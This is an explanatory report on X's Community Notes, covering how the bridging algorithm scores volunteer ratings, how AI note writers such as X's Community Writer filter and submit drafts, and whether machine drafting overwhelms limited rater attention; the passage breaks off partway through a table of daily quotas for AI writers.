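# Volunteer raters as the bottleneck for AI-written fact-check notes

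## How volunteers decide which notes are shown, and how AI writers joined

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking programme of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes, usually with links to sources, on posts they think may mislead, and other volunteers rate those notes. The public sees a note under a post only if, in the words of X's help page, "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful. Twitter began the programme in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, renamed it in November 2022 and opened it to the rest of the world over the following two years. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar features. Since September 2025, automated accounts known as AI writers have also been able to propose notes on X, but they cannot rate them. By mid-2026 they were writing about half of the notes that the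 public sees.

### From proposal to verdict

A note starts when a volunteer finds a doubtful post, writes a correction or missing context, and fills in a short form on what is wrong with the post. Before they can write notes, newcomers have to rate other people's notes and build up a record of ratings that match the eventual verdicts, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*.

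At this stage only people enrolled in the programme can see the note. Each of them can rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as biased language or incorrect information. Rating is voluntary, and much depends on who happens to see the post. In the pilot, raters had a dedicated page of notes that needed more ratings, but they gave most of their ratings on posts they came across while using Twitter normally. As a result, people who followed a post's author were more likely than others to rate a note on it, according to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter staff set out the scoring method.

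A note begins with the status "Needs More Ratings". If the scoring method finds enough support across viewpoints, the status changes to "Currently Rated Helpful" and X publishes the note under the post. If the volunteers reject the note, the status becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful" and the public never sees it. Otherwise the note stays at "Needs More Ratings". Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that 87.1% of the notes they examined had this status. The label is a little misleading, because it covers notes that hardly anyone rated as well as notes that many people rated without agreeing. A note's score can rise or fall as more ratings come in, so a published note can stop being shown.

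### The bridging algorithm

Until 28 February 2022, the programme counted votes, and a note needed 84% of its raters to find it helpful. But raters tend to favour notes from their own political side and mark down notes from the other, so a large enough bloc could get a note published by itself. Twitter replaced the rule with what it calls a bridging algorithm, which publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

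Suppose a rater nearly always approves of notes correcting one party's politicians and disapproves of notes correcting the other's. We learn a good deal about a note when this rater approves of it against habit, but very little when the approval was predictable from the rater's history. The algorithm works out how much of each rating the rater's habits and viewpoint would explain, and credits the note with the rest.

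In full, the model treats every rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = global average + rater leniency + note quality + viewpoint match + noise

or, in symbols, with *u* for the rater and *n* for the note:

*r*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ + *ε*ᵤₙ

The rating *r* is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, with "somewhat helpful" in between. The global average *μ* reflects how readily raters as a whole mark notes helpful. Leniency, *i*ᵤ, is high for a generous rater and low for a harsh one. The viewpoint match multiplies the rater's position on a single scale by the note's position on the same scale, which raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if they differ. Noise, *ε*, is whatever the other terms fail to explain. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) includes *ε* in its equation, while Wojcik and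 colleagues omit it because their equation is for the predicted rating. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's quality score, which determines whether the note is shown.

The algorithm infers all positions from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right, so "viewpoint" is shorthand for a pattern of agreement and disagreement. Bertani and colleagues caution that this pattern may include disagreements unrelated to political party.

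The algorithm fits the model by finding the values that bring predicted ratings closest to actual ones, with a penalty for large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on the note's quality score was five times the penalty on the viewpoint positions (0.15 against 0.03). This difference matters a lot because when a note's support could come from either its quality or the politics of the people who happened to rate it, attributing the support to politics incurs a smaller penalty, so the quality score stays low.

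An invented example shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose the global average is 0.2, raters are neither lenient nor harsh, and each rater's viewpoint is fixed at +1 or −1. Under the 2022 penalties, a note that ten raters at +1 all mark helpful gets a quality score of only about 0.13. If the ten are split evenly between +1 and −1 and all mark the note helpful, the score is around 0.7 or higher, because no position on the viewpoint scale could explain approval from both ends. If the five at +1 approve and the five at −1 disapprove, the score is below 0.3.

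A note needs a score of about 0.40 to be published. In the 2022 version, a note scoring −0.08 or lower was rejected, and one scoring between the two thresholds was neither published nor rejected. Of the three invented notes, only the one with approval from both ends would be published, although the note with one-sided support also had ten helpful ratings out of ten. X now runs several variants of the model, but the original and the variants closest to it still account for most published notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found no published note from these models with a score under 0.4.

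The algorithm excludes some ratings. Wojcik and colleagues describe a first pass that leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have given fewer than ten ratings. The algorithm then drops any remaining rater whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, applies a further test to raters who have also written notes, and fits the model again. In the pilot data, these later checks removed about half of the remaining raters and ratings.

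In practice, publishing a note takes more ratings than the formal minimum. A note generally needs at least 10 ratings to be published and at least 5 to be rejected, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme for X. If a note's first 10 ratings all come from one side, it still has to wait for a rating from the other.

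Twitter replaced simple voting with a bridging algorithm. In the company's own survey experiments, people found notes chosen by the algorithm more helpful than notes chosen by the alternatives, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans. That is decent evidence of broader appeal, though it comes from the company that built the algorithm. However, when Bertani and colleagues applied both rules to notes from before and after the switch, the bridging algorithm reached a verdict on a smaller share of them than majority rule did.

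### Who writes and who rates

Far more people rate notes than write them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that around 40,000 people write at least one note in a given month, a level that has held since the second half of 2024. Including those who rate at least one note, about 605,000 people are active each month, or roughly fifteen for every writer. By June 2026, some 1.4 million people had written or rated at least once since the programme began.

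These are counts of people, so they are a poor measure of effort. The 605,000 figure counts someone who rates a single note in a month the same as someone who rates hundreds. All the raters are unpaid and can scroll past a note without rating it.

For the first four and a half years, people also wrote all the notes. A published note appeared on average 26 hours after the post it corrected, while a typical post gets half its reposts within about six hours, according to earlier measurements that Bertani and colleagues cite. Researching a claim and drafting a neutral summary take time, and language models had become reasonably good at both.

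### The arrival of AI writers

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025), Li, De and colleagues, several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed that people and language models should both write notes. All notes would go into one pool, and only people would rate them. The researchers reasoned that trust in the programme comes from who rates the notes, regardless of who writes them. X announced the scheme on 1 July 2025 with the words "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", in a post that The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reproduced.

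Through the scheme's public interface, a developer's software can fetch posts that may need a note, submit drafts and follow the results. In many cases, users have pressed a button to request a note on the post or have replied to it asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the claim is true. A new AI writer has to pass automated quality checks before its notes go to raters, and X then limits how many it may submit each day. Raters see the notes labelled as AI-generated. The notes are otherwise treated like any others, with the same three statuses and the same bar of about 0.40.

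One outside operator, the researcher Renée DiResta, built an AI writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an account that monitors note requests on election claims and searches for evidence, using several models to sort the requests, draft the notes and check one another's work. Software does most of the labour, but DiResta chooses to approve each draft before it goes to raters, which the interface does not require.

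X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025, and growth was quick:

- **September 2025.** AI writers proposed 93 notes in the month, by the count in the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of X's public data.
- **Autumn 2025.** Eight AI accounts were writing between 5 and 10% of the notes visible to the public each day, Columbia Journalism Review reported. One of them, under the alias "zesty walnut grackle", topped the contributor ranking in Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, with 1,143 notes proposed and 174 published. The human contributor with the next-highest number of published notes had proposed 443 and published 105.
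- **February 2026.** The monthly figure reached 8,109 AI notes. People, meanwhile, went on writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month, so the machines' output came on top of theirs.
- **May 2026.** Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all published notes in the first three weeks of the month, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

(In February 2026 X also began a separate pilot, Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note on request and contributors refine it through ratings and suggestions. Miller and colleagues leave these notes out of their figures.)

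For most of this time, it was unclear who ran the accounts. Their aliases did not identify the operators, and in May Indicator still described them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. The answer became clear around the end of September 2026, when Miller and colleagues published their paper and released the code of the Community Writer, note-writing software that X's own Community Notes team runs through several accounts. In June 2026, the software wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of all published ones. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reported with two journalists from Indicator that six Community Writer accounts produced more than 90% of AI-written notes and 55% of all published notes in September.

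The team says its software uses only the public interface and obeys the same limits as everyone else's. DiResta and the Indicator journalists accept that raters still decide which notes are shown, but they doubt that outsiders compete on equal terms. Outsiders have to pay for access to X's data and to Grok, while X's engineers do not. Both points can be true, because the team can follow the same rules as outsiders and still spend less on drafting notes.

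The volume of notes matters more to raters than who owns the accounts. The Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts in June 2026, several times what all the human authors propose in a month, although its filters held most of them back. X could double the number of drafts by running more software, but it can't double the ratings that way because they come only from people who choose to read and judge notes.

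## The view that machine drafting overwhelms raters

The main objection to AI writers appeared in July 2025, in the same week as X's announcement. Alexios Mantzarlis, a journalist at Indicator and co-author of the Arjmandi-Lari study, called the idea fundamentally flawed because the programme was already short of ratings. In a given month, more than 85% of notes were marked "Needs More Ratings". Mantzarlis argued that letting software write notes but not rate them would "further overwhelm the program's capacity to append valuable notes to tweets".

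Mantzarlis saw some uses for automation. A fact-checking organisation could run a bot that attaches a finding it has already published to every post repeating the same falsehood, and an agency with live earthquake data could correct rumours quickly. The most prolific contributor at the time was a security firm that already used an automated process to flag phishing links. But Mantzarlis worried about the volume of AI-written notes. People were writing fewer notes than at any time since the programme opened to all users, and Mantzarlis suspected that X wanted AI writers partly to make up the shortfall. However, a draft does nothing for the public until raters have judged it. Mantzarlis expected the bots to displace human writers by outproducing them, and X to eventually let AI rate notes too.

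Only days earlier, Li and colleagues, three of them from X's Community Notes team, had listed "rater overload" among the risks in the June 2025 paper that proposed AI writers. They considered limiting AI writers to posts that are widely seen, probably misleading or already flagged by users, but warned that language models could still write notes for all such posts and greatly increase the number waiting for a verdict. Raters might be unable to keep up, or they might rate enough notes overall but spread their attention so thinly that the most important notes get too little.

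So the critic and the designers agreed on the mechanism but disagreed about whether better selection and the reuse of approved notes could contain it.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose raters give 30,000 ratings in some period and spread them evenly across all notes. If there are 1,000 notes, each gets 30 ratings. If there are 4,000, each gets 7.5, which is below the 10 or so that a note needs in practice to be published. The public then sees none of the notes, even though the raters have done as much work as before. The limit in this example is about 3,000 notes.

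Rejecting a note takes only about five ratings, so at 7.5 ratings per note, raters could still reject bad notes but could not get good ones published.

Dilution can also do harm by delaying notes. A note that gets two ratings an hour has ten after five hours, but at one an hour it needs ten hours. A typical post has had half its reposts after about six hours.

A less obvious effect comes from the scoring formula. The algorithm first adjusts each rating by subtracting what the global average, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint match would predict. If the note's position on the viewpoint scale is held fixed, its quality score, as Goyal and colleagues write it, is

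quality score = sum of adjusted ratings ÷ (*n* + λ)

where *n* is the number of ratings and λ is the strength of the penalty on large scores. Without λ this would be a plain average. With it, the score comes out as if λ extra raters had each contributed a zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it protects against taking a handful of enthusiastic ratings too seriously. A few zeros barely move the average of 100 ratings, but they pull down the average of eight by a lot.

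Take a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.48, and let λ be 2 for illustration. On 20 ratings it scores 9.6 ÷ 22, or 0.436, and clears the bar of about 0.40. On eight ratings it scores 3.84 ÷ 10, or 0.384, and fails, although raters liked it just as much. Here are both effects together, again with 30,000 ratings spread evenly:

| Notes proposed | Ratings per note | Score of a note averaging 0.48 | Outcome |
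|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.450 | Publishable |
| 1,500 | 20 | 0.436 | Publishable |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0.400 | On the line |
| 3,750 | 8 | 0.384 | Stuck |
| 4,000 | 7.5 | 0.379 | Stuck |

Shrinkage matters most for notes that are good but not outstanding, because they can need many more ratings than the minimum of ten. A note with average *a* needs at least 0.40λ ÷ (*a* − 0.40) ratings to reach 0.40. With λ at 2, that is 10 ratings for an average of 0.48, 20 for 0.44, and 40 for 0.42. A note averaging 0.60 would need only four, so it has to wait only for the ten-rating minimum.

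The published penalty weights can't be put directly into the formula as λ, because their effect depends on how the software scales them. Goyal and colleagues used a weight of 0.02 in their fit. If the software adds up the errors over all ratings, λ is 0.02, shrinkage is negligible, and the note with eight ratings would score 0.479. If the software instead averages the errors over ratings and the penalty over notes, λ is the weight multiplied by the average number of ratings per note. That average was about 123 in their data, which gives a λ of roughly 2.5. The same calculation for X's 2022 weight of 0.15, with the pilot's ten or so ratings per note, gives about 1.6. A λ of 2 is therefore plausible if the software averages, but far too high if it sums.

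Simulations support the broader point that sparse ratings keep good notes from being published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on simulated notes whose true quality they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings as sparse and uneven as on X, and the algorithm missed more than 40% of the deserving notes in every condition they tried. The two simulations also differed in how much the notes varied in quality, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole difference.

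However, the increase in notes on X has been much smaller than fourfold. In June 2026 the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes. If everyone else wrote as many notes as they would have anyway, that software raised the total by about 70%. If ratings were split evenly among notes, a note that would have had 30 ratings would get about 18, which is still enough. Notes that would have had between 10 and 16 ratings would fall below the ten they need.

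### Why raters do not spread themselves evenly

All of this assumes that ratings are a fixed stock which raters deal out equally. Neither half of that assumption is right.

Raters choose what to rate, and Wojcik and colleagues found in the pilot that they mostly choose from what they happen to see while browsing. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that notes on claims that are harder to check receive fewer ratings. X also steers raters' attention to some extent, by giving priority to notes by "top writers" when it notifies contributors that a note needs rating. According to Miller and colleagues, only 3.5% of active human writers held that status in June 2026.

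In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), human-written notes had an average of 75.6 raters but a median of 23. The average is much higher because a small number of notes on popular posts attract a great many raters.

This makes the average number of ratings per note a poor guide to harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 notes with 30 ratings each, if the 3,000 new notes are all on obscure posts and get one rating each, the average still drops to 7.5. But the original notes keep 27 ratings each, and hardly any of them are harmed. If the new notes are on the same popular posts as the old ones, and get there first, the average could be identical and the damage much greater.

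New notes may also prompt ratings that nobody would otherwise have given. They give people something to rate on posts that had no note, and someone who sees two notes on one post can rate both.

However, uneven attention makes a shortage of ratings worse in one respect. An author's followers are overrepresented among the raters, so most of a note's raters may come from one side. If 80% do, a note with 30 ratings will almost certainly include some from the other side, but a note with only ten has about an 11% chance of including none. In that case, the bridging algorithm cannot find any cross-viewpoint support.

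### What early notes gain

The best evidence on how much timing matters is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), by Li and Bakker, who had also worked on the June 2025 proposal. They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to the end of January 2026. It submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, so the researchers could compare how many ratings each kind received.

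Across the whole sample, the median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note received 51. Part of this gap comes from the choice of posts. On almost half of them, only the AI writer had proposed a note (Li and Bakker left other AI writers out), and fewer raters may have seen those posts. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, the gap was smaller but still large, with medians of 29 for AI notes and 51 for human ones.

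Most of the remaining gap seems to have arisen because AI notes arrived later. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw a problem. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. An earlier note has more time to collect ratings and a more prominent position. When the two notes arrived within an hour of each other, the medians were 54 for AI notes and 57 for human notes, a difference well within chance. With a 30-minute window, the AI notes were slightly ahead (64 against 55), and with a 90-minute window, the two were about level again.

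These comparisons suggest that raters do not avoid notes because of the AI label. But the samples are small. Only 190 AI notes, or 12%, had a human note within the hour, and their median of 54 ratings is more than double the median for all the AI notes. These notes must have been on busy posts, where raters were plentiful and dilution should do the least harm.

Another part of the same study comes close to testing dilution directly. To compare notes fairly, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then reran X's algorithm. This left 13,721 ratings on 1,674 notes, or about eight per note. In the full data, 13% of AI notes and 18% of human notes had been published. In the reduced data, only about 2% of either kind passed. The average quality score also fell, from 0.25 to 0.21 for AI notes and from 0.24 to 0.18 for human notes. The remaining raters had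 much the same leniency and political leanings as the rest, and the posts covered similar topics. Li and Bakker attribute the drop to the loss of ratings. Some of it may instead reflect which notes were left, since a post needed at least two notes to be included, but a drop is what we would expect with fewer ratings per note.

The penalty for having few ratings also shows up when the researchers set a minimum number of ratings. Human notes were still published somewhat more often than AI notes among those with at least ten ratings (20.9% against 18.7%), but the gap disappeared among those with at least 30 (27.0% against 27.9%). Popular posts and good notes both attract raters, and a published note can go on collecting ratings after its verdict, so these figures don't show that 20 more ratings would have gotten the other notes published.

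Some evidence also suggests that the number of ratings volunteers give is not fixed. Of the 42,521 raters in the study, more than 10,000 rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post at least once, so rating one note did not always keep them from rating the other. It is unknown how they would otherwise have spent the time the second rating took.

By June 2026 the Community Writer had qualified for X's larger feeds, which list a post after much weaker signs of doubt, such as one user asking Grok whether it is true. The median post in the largest feed was about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer was now first on 60% of the posts where it and at least one other writer had both left notes. The other writers include rival AI accounts, which it nearly always beat, so its lead over human writers alone is probably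 a bit smaller.

If early notes draw more ratings, this may have reversed the disadvantage, so that human notes on shared posts now arrive second and get less attention. That would be a more worrying kind of dilution than an even split, because it would fall on people who had chosen to write about the same post. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, AI notes still had fewer raters overall, with a median of 12 against 23 for human notes, but those figures mix shared posts with posts that only one kind of writer covered.

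### Whether the prediction came true

If AI writers had swamped a fixed supply of ratings, the share of stuck notes should have risen after September 2025, and the number of published notes should have stalled or fallen.

The share of stuck notes hardly moved after AI writers arrived. Truong and colleagues cite 87.7% for January 2021 to January 2025, before there were any AI writers. Mantzarlis put the monthly figure above 85% in July 2025. In October 2026, after a year of AI notes, it was 88%, and DiResta and the Indicator journalists, including Mantzarlis, described it as "pretty stable" over three years.

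Miller and colleagues found that X published 86% more notes a day in the four weeks ending 20 September 2026 than in the four weeks ending 1 September 2025, the day before it admitted the first AI writer. This counts notes by both people and AI. The simple version of the overload argument, in which more drafts lead to fewer published notes, is therefore wrong. Either raters supplied more ratings, or the same number of ratings produced more published notes, or both.

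The 86% increase is measured from the summer of 2025, when human output was at a low. The final weeks fell in the run-up to the US midterm elections, when there may have been more to correct and more people interested in correcting it. But these effects would have to be very large to explain away a near-doubling.

The stable share of notes stuck without a verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. A rise from 85% to 88% would cut the share of notes that reach a verdict from 15% to 12%, a drop of one fifth. The stuck share also doesn't show how many of the notes that reach a verdict are published. Truong and colleagues report that the published share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, within the three years that DiResta and the journalists call stable. AI writers can't have caused that decline, because it came before them, but it supports Mantzarlis's premise that the programme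 was already struggling to get notes published.

If the number of proposed notes rises and 88% of them are still stuck, the backlog grows in proportion. How much additional ratings would help depends on whether notes are stuck because they have too few raters or because their raters don't agree. X's growth figures for AI notes also leave out the demand for raters from Collaborative Notes, the separate pilot with Grok. Those notes had an average of 25.7 raters each, but a median of only five.

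The total number of published notes can also rise while people get fewer of theirs published. If we index the daily number to 100 just before the AI writers arrived, when people wrote every note, it was 186 a year later. According to DiResta and the journalists, accounts running the Community Writer wrote 55% of published notes in September 2026, or about 102 of the 186. That leaves 84 for everyone else, including a few by other AI writers. By this rough calculation, people were getting at least a sixth fewer notes published each day than a year earlier. The two sources cover slightly different dates and may count collaborative notes differently, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

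This fits Mantzarlis's prediction that bots would displace people, but it does not establish that they did so by taking ratings. A volunteer who opens a misleading post and finds a decent AI note already there has little reason to write another. The decline in human writing that Mantzarlis described may also have continued for reasons unrelated to AI notes. Either would reduce the number of published human notes, even if each human note received as many ratings as before.

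No published study appears to have measured whether human-written notes now receive fewer ratings than they did before AI writers arrived. The difference between Li and Bakker's median of 51 for human notes in the winter of 2025–26 and the later study's median of 23 does not establish a decline, because Li and Bakker looked only at posts that users had already flagged and that their AI writer had chosen. Those posts were likely to be more visible than average, while the later figure covers human notes more broadly.

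A proper test would compare human notes from before and after September 2025 on posts of similar popularity, topic and age, separating posts with an AI note from those without one. If human notes lost ratings only on posts with an AI note, competition between notes on the same post would be the likely cause. If they lost ratings on all posts, the shortage would be more general, though a fall in the number of active raters could produce the same pattern. X publishes the notes and ratings, so outside researchers could do most of this work.

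## The view that filtered machine drafting saves raters' effort

Miller and colleagues, from X's Community Notes team, agree with the team's critics that rater attention is a finite resource. One of their goals for the Community Writer is to get as many published notes as possible from the ratings it uses. To avoid overloading raters, they filter drafts first. Software produces drafts so easily that it can discard most of them and show raters only those with a reasonable chance of being published.

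In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, submitted notes on about 40,000 of them and had notes published on about 3,600. How much effort this filtering saves raters depends on how good the filters are, and on whether anything limits the total number of notes when several accounts submit them at once.

### Feeds ranked by demand

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers get their posts from feeds that X builds from users' requests. X introduced the request button in July 2024, and Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, counted 5.9 million requests about 2.4 million posts in its first ten months. Only 6.3% of those posts received the five requests that X then required before alerting its top writers. These posts drew more than half of all requests, so demand is concentrated enough to work as a first filter.

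X sorts posts into four feeds by the strength of demand. It counts explicit requests and weaker signals such as questions to Grok, and it takes into account how earlier requests by the same people turned out. AI writers have to earn access to the larger feeds:

| Feed | Signal required | Posts per day | Share of all posts with a published human note | Record a writer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
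| Small | Several requests, strongest demand | 428 | 24.3% | Admission only |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 52.5% | 100 notes written, hit rate of at least 5%, at most 10% rejected |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 70.3% | Same as Large |
| XXL | One weaker signal | 24,389 | 73.4% | Same, plus 100 more published than rejected notes in 90 days |

By these figures, a post in the smallest feed is about 19 times as likely to have a published human-written note as a post in the largest feed.

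Moving from the XL feed to the XXL feed nearly quadruples the number of posts but adds only three percentage points of coverage. The main benefit is that posts arrive sooner. The median post is almost nine hours old when it enters the XL feed but about three hours old when it enters the XXL feed, where a tenth of posts arrive within nine minutes. However, the XXL feed also contains many more posts that need no note.

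A request for a note also doesn't mean that the post contains anything to correct. Mahadevan, in *What X surfaces to AI Note Writers*, used a language model to sort the posts that X had offered to one independent bot. Of these, 23.3% contained no factual claim, only snark, vague reactions or emotion. Another 27.3% were about US politics, and most of those were opinion or commentary. A writer that answered every request would give raters a lot of pointless notes.

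### Predicting which posts will get a published note

Before drafting a note, the Community Writer uses a small neural network, the Notable Post Model, to estimate whether a post is likely to end up with a published note. The team trains the model on past posts from the feeds, each labeled by whether any writer, human or AI, got a note published on it.

The model uses the post's text, language and age, whether it has images or video, and how many views, likes, replies and reposts it has. It also uses facts about the author, such as follower numbers, what happened to earlier notes on the author's posts and whether the account is a known parody. The software saves these figures each time a post appears in a feed, because otherwise the model would learn from the post's eventual popularity, which nobody knows when the decision has to be made.

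The model is partly predicting how many people will see a post. A false post that hardly anyone sees is unlikely to attract the ten or so ratings that a note needs to be published, however good the note is. Dropping the post saves raters from spending the few ratings it would get on a note that would probably never be published.

The filter is off for the Small feed and strictest for the XXL feed, where it passes only 17.1% of posts. Miller and colleagues report that filtering reduces the XXL feed's coverage of posts on which people got a note published from 73.4% to 55.8%. The filter therefore removes 83% of the feed's posts but keeps about three quarters of those that deserved a note, at least in the raters' view. On the XL feed, it removes 46% and keeps 92%.

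The filter loses a quarter of the good candidates, but their posts can get another chance at a note, in which case the main harm is delay. As more users ask for a note, the post can move to a smaller feed, where the filter is looser or absent. The software also reprocesses, after a 45-minute wait, posts that it first processed within 45 minutes of their appearance.

### Discarding drafts

If a post passes, two versions of Grok research it with web and X searches. One is a general model with a long prompt, and the other has had extra training on Community Notes data. Each either declines to write a note or produces up to three candidates. A separate scoring model called ClaimOpinion then picks the best candidate from each version by estimating whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

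In the four feeds, the writing models produced a draft for about 71% of the posts they could have written on. The surviving drafts then have to pass several checks, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

- **Helpfulness.** A version of Grok trained on past notes predicts whether raters will approve the draft. The software asks it five times, and sets a lower bar where users have shown more demand for a note.
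- **Recent mistakes.** Another model compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest published notes and its 100 latest rejected or withdrawn ones. It is supposed to discard a draft only if the draft repeats a specific error.
- **Sources for images and video.** For posts with media, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages that the draft cites. If a draft says that a photo is old, the source has to show the same photo. A draft that fails can still pass if three further checks all approve it.

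If the software's first note is still unpublished after one hour, and again after three, the software drafts a new version. Another model then checks the draft for new claims, better sources or tighter wording, so that raters don't have to judge nearly identical notes. In June, the software drafted revisions for 35,993 posts and submitted them for only 1,363.

Language models are known to be weak at judging whether a post needs a note. The AI writer that Li and Bakker ran declined 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they did not seem misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Even so, on posts with both AI and human notes, critical raters chose "not needed" in 36.6% of their ratings of the AI notes, compared with 25.7% for the human notes. The AI writer had often taken jokes, satire or personal opinions literally. The R Street Institute also found that raters' most common complaint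 about AI notes in general was that they were unnecessary.

The Community Writer's rejectors run after the stage where Li and Bakker's software stopped, and a model trained on raters' verdicts should catch some unnecessary notes. But Miller and colleagues do not report how often raters marked as unnecessary the notes that got through, so it is hard to know how much of the problem remains.

### Withdrawing notes after the first ratings

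The last filter uses raters' own ratings. Every 60 seconds, the Community Writer fetches the latest ratings of its notes and estimates whether each note still has a realistic chance of success. If not, it deletes the note so that raters no longer see it.

The estimate comes from logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into a probability. The inputs are counts of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings, and the reasons raters ticked. X supplies separate counts for raters at each end of the viewpoint scale and for those near the middle. The team trained the model on snapshots from the first 30 ratings of old notes, because a model trained on complete records would be poor at judging a note with only a few ratings.

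The software can delete a note after three or four ratings if the model is very confident, and it requires less confidence from five ratings on. Three ratings is fewer than the five or so that raters need to reject a note, and far fewer than a disputed note on a popular post can collect.

The danger is that the first few raters are unrepresentative. Suppose a note is deleted if its first three ratings are all "not helpful". If 80% of all raters would approve of the note and its early raters are a random sample, the chance of deletion is less than 1%. But people who follow a post's author are overrepresented among raters, and they may dislike a correction. If only 40% of the early raters approve of such notes, the chance rises to about 22%.

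The counts by viewpoint should help, because the model can learn that three objections from one side are weaker evidence than three from across the scale. Miller and colleagues found that its predictions improve as ratings accumulate, as we would expect, so the earliest deletions are based on its weakest predictions. The stricter standard for three or four ratings is therefore sensible.

Not every AI writer can use this method, because X gives live ratings only to accounts that meet the XXL feed's requirement of 100 more notes published than rejected in 90 days. A smaller operator would have to get many good notes published before it could spare raters by withdrawing weak ones early.

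### What got through in June 2026

Miller and colleagues froze the system for four weeks, from 2 to 29 June, and counted the posts that survived each stage:

| Source of posts | Posts | Passed post prediction | Draft written | Note submitted | Note published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large feed | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL feed | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
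| XXL feed | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Second attempts | 182,143 | 14,253 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revised notes | 37,388 | 36,632 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |
| Sum | | | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 |

The sums are somewhat higher than the number of different posts, because one post can appear in several rows. They are also lower than the number of drafts, because the two models can write up to six candidates for a single post.

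The software submitted a note on about one in six of the posts for which it had drafted one. By the end of the month, 9.1% of the posts with a submitted note had a published note.

If the software had submitted one note for every drafted post, raters would have faced about 300,000 notes in the period instead of 98,000. Other writers proposed roughly 58,000 of those, judging by the Community Writer's 41% share. If ratings were spread evenly, a note that would have received 30 ratings without the software's notes would receive about 18 with the filtered output and only about six with the unfiltered output, too few for publication. The comparison is rough, but it shows that filters can keep an otherwise impossible load tolerable for raters.

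The four feeds also have similar publication rates, between 7.9% and 10.5%, although a far smaller share of posts in the XXL feed deserves a note. The team got this result by filtering the XXL feed harder, submitting notes for only 11.7% of the drafted posts, compared with 28.4% for the Small feed. So the software can work through much less promising material without giving raters a worse selection.

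The rate is lower than earlier figures for AI notes. In the R Street Institute's data for September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes were published. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the June figure covers a single program and includes notes that were only a day or two old when Miller and colleagues checked them. If the drop is real, the move into larger feeds doesn't explain it, since the rate was no higher in the Small feed than in the XXL feed.

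The table can't show how many good notes the rejectors threw away. No rater saw the discarded drafts, so there is no outside check on them as there is for post prediction, where people kept writing notes on the posts that the model had dropped. If 2% of the roughly 200,000 discarded drafts would have been published, the rejectors threw away about 4,000 publishable notes, more than the software actually got published. Discarding them could still have been right, because raters would have had to look at 50 notes for each one published.

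The team could learn how often its rejectors are wrong by submitting a random 1% of the discarded drafts for a month. This would add only about 70 notes a day for raters across the whole platform. It would also show whether the rejectors wrongly reject drafts more often on some topics, which is a reasonable worry about models trained to repeat raters' past choices.

### The quota for AI writers

Everything described so far, except the feeds, is a design choice specific to the Community Writer. Developers of other AI writers can filter as much or as little as they like, so X also needs rules that apply to all AI writers.

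The first rule is an admission test on an account's latest 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. ClaimOpinion then scores the notes. At least 30% must score above the worst fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score among the worst twentieth. These ClaimOpinion thresholds are low, and only five of the 65 accounts that began the test failed them. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but never put a note before raters, and the remaining 32 went on to write for raters.

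After admission, the number of notes that an account may submit each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (published − rejected) ÷ all notes counted

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 300 × hit rate, but at least 5 |
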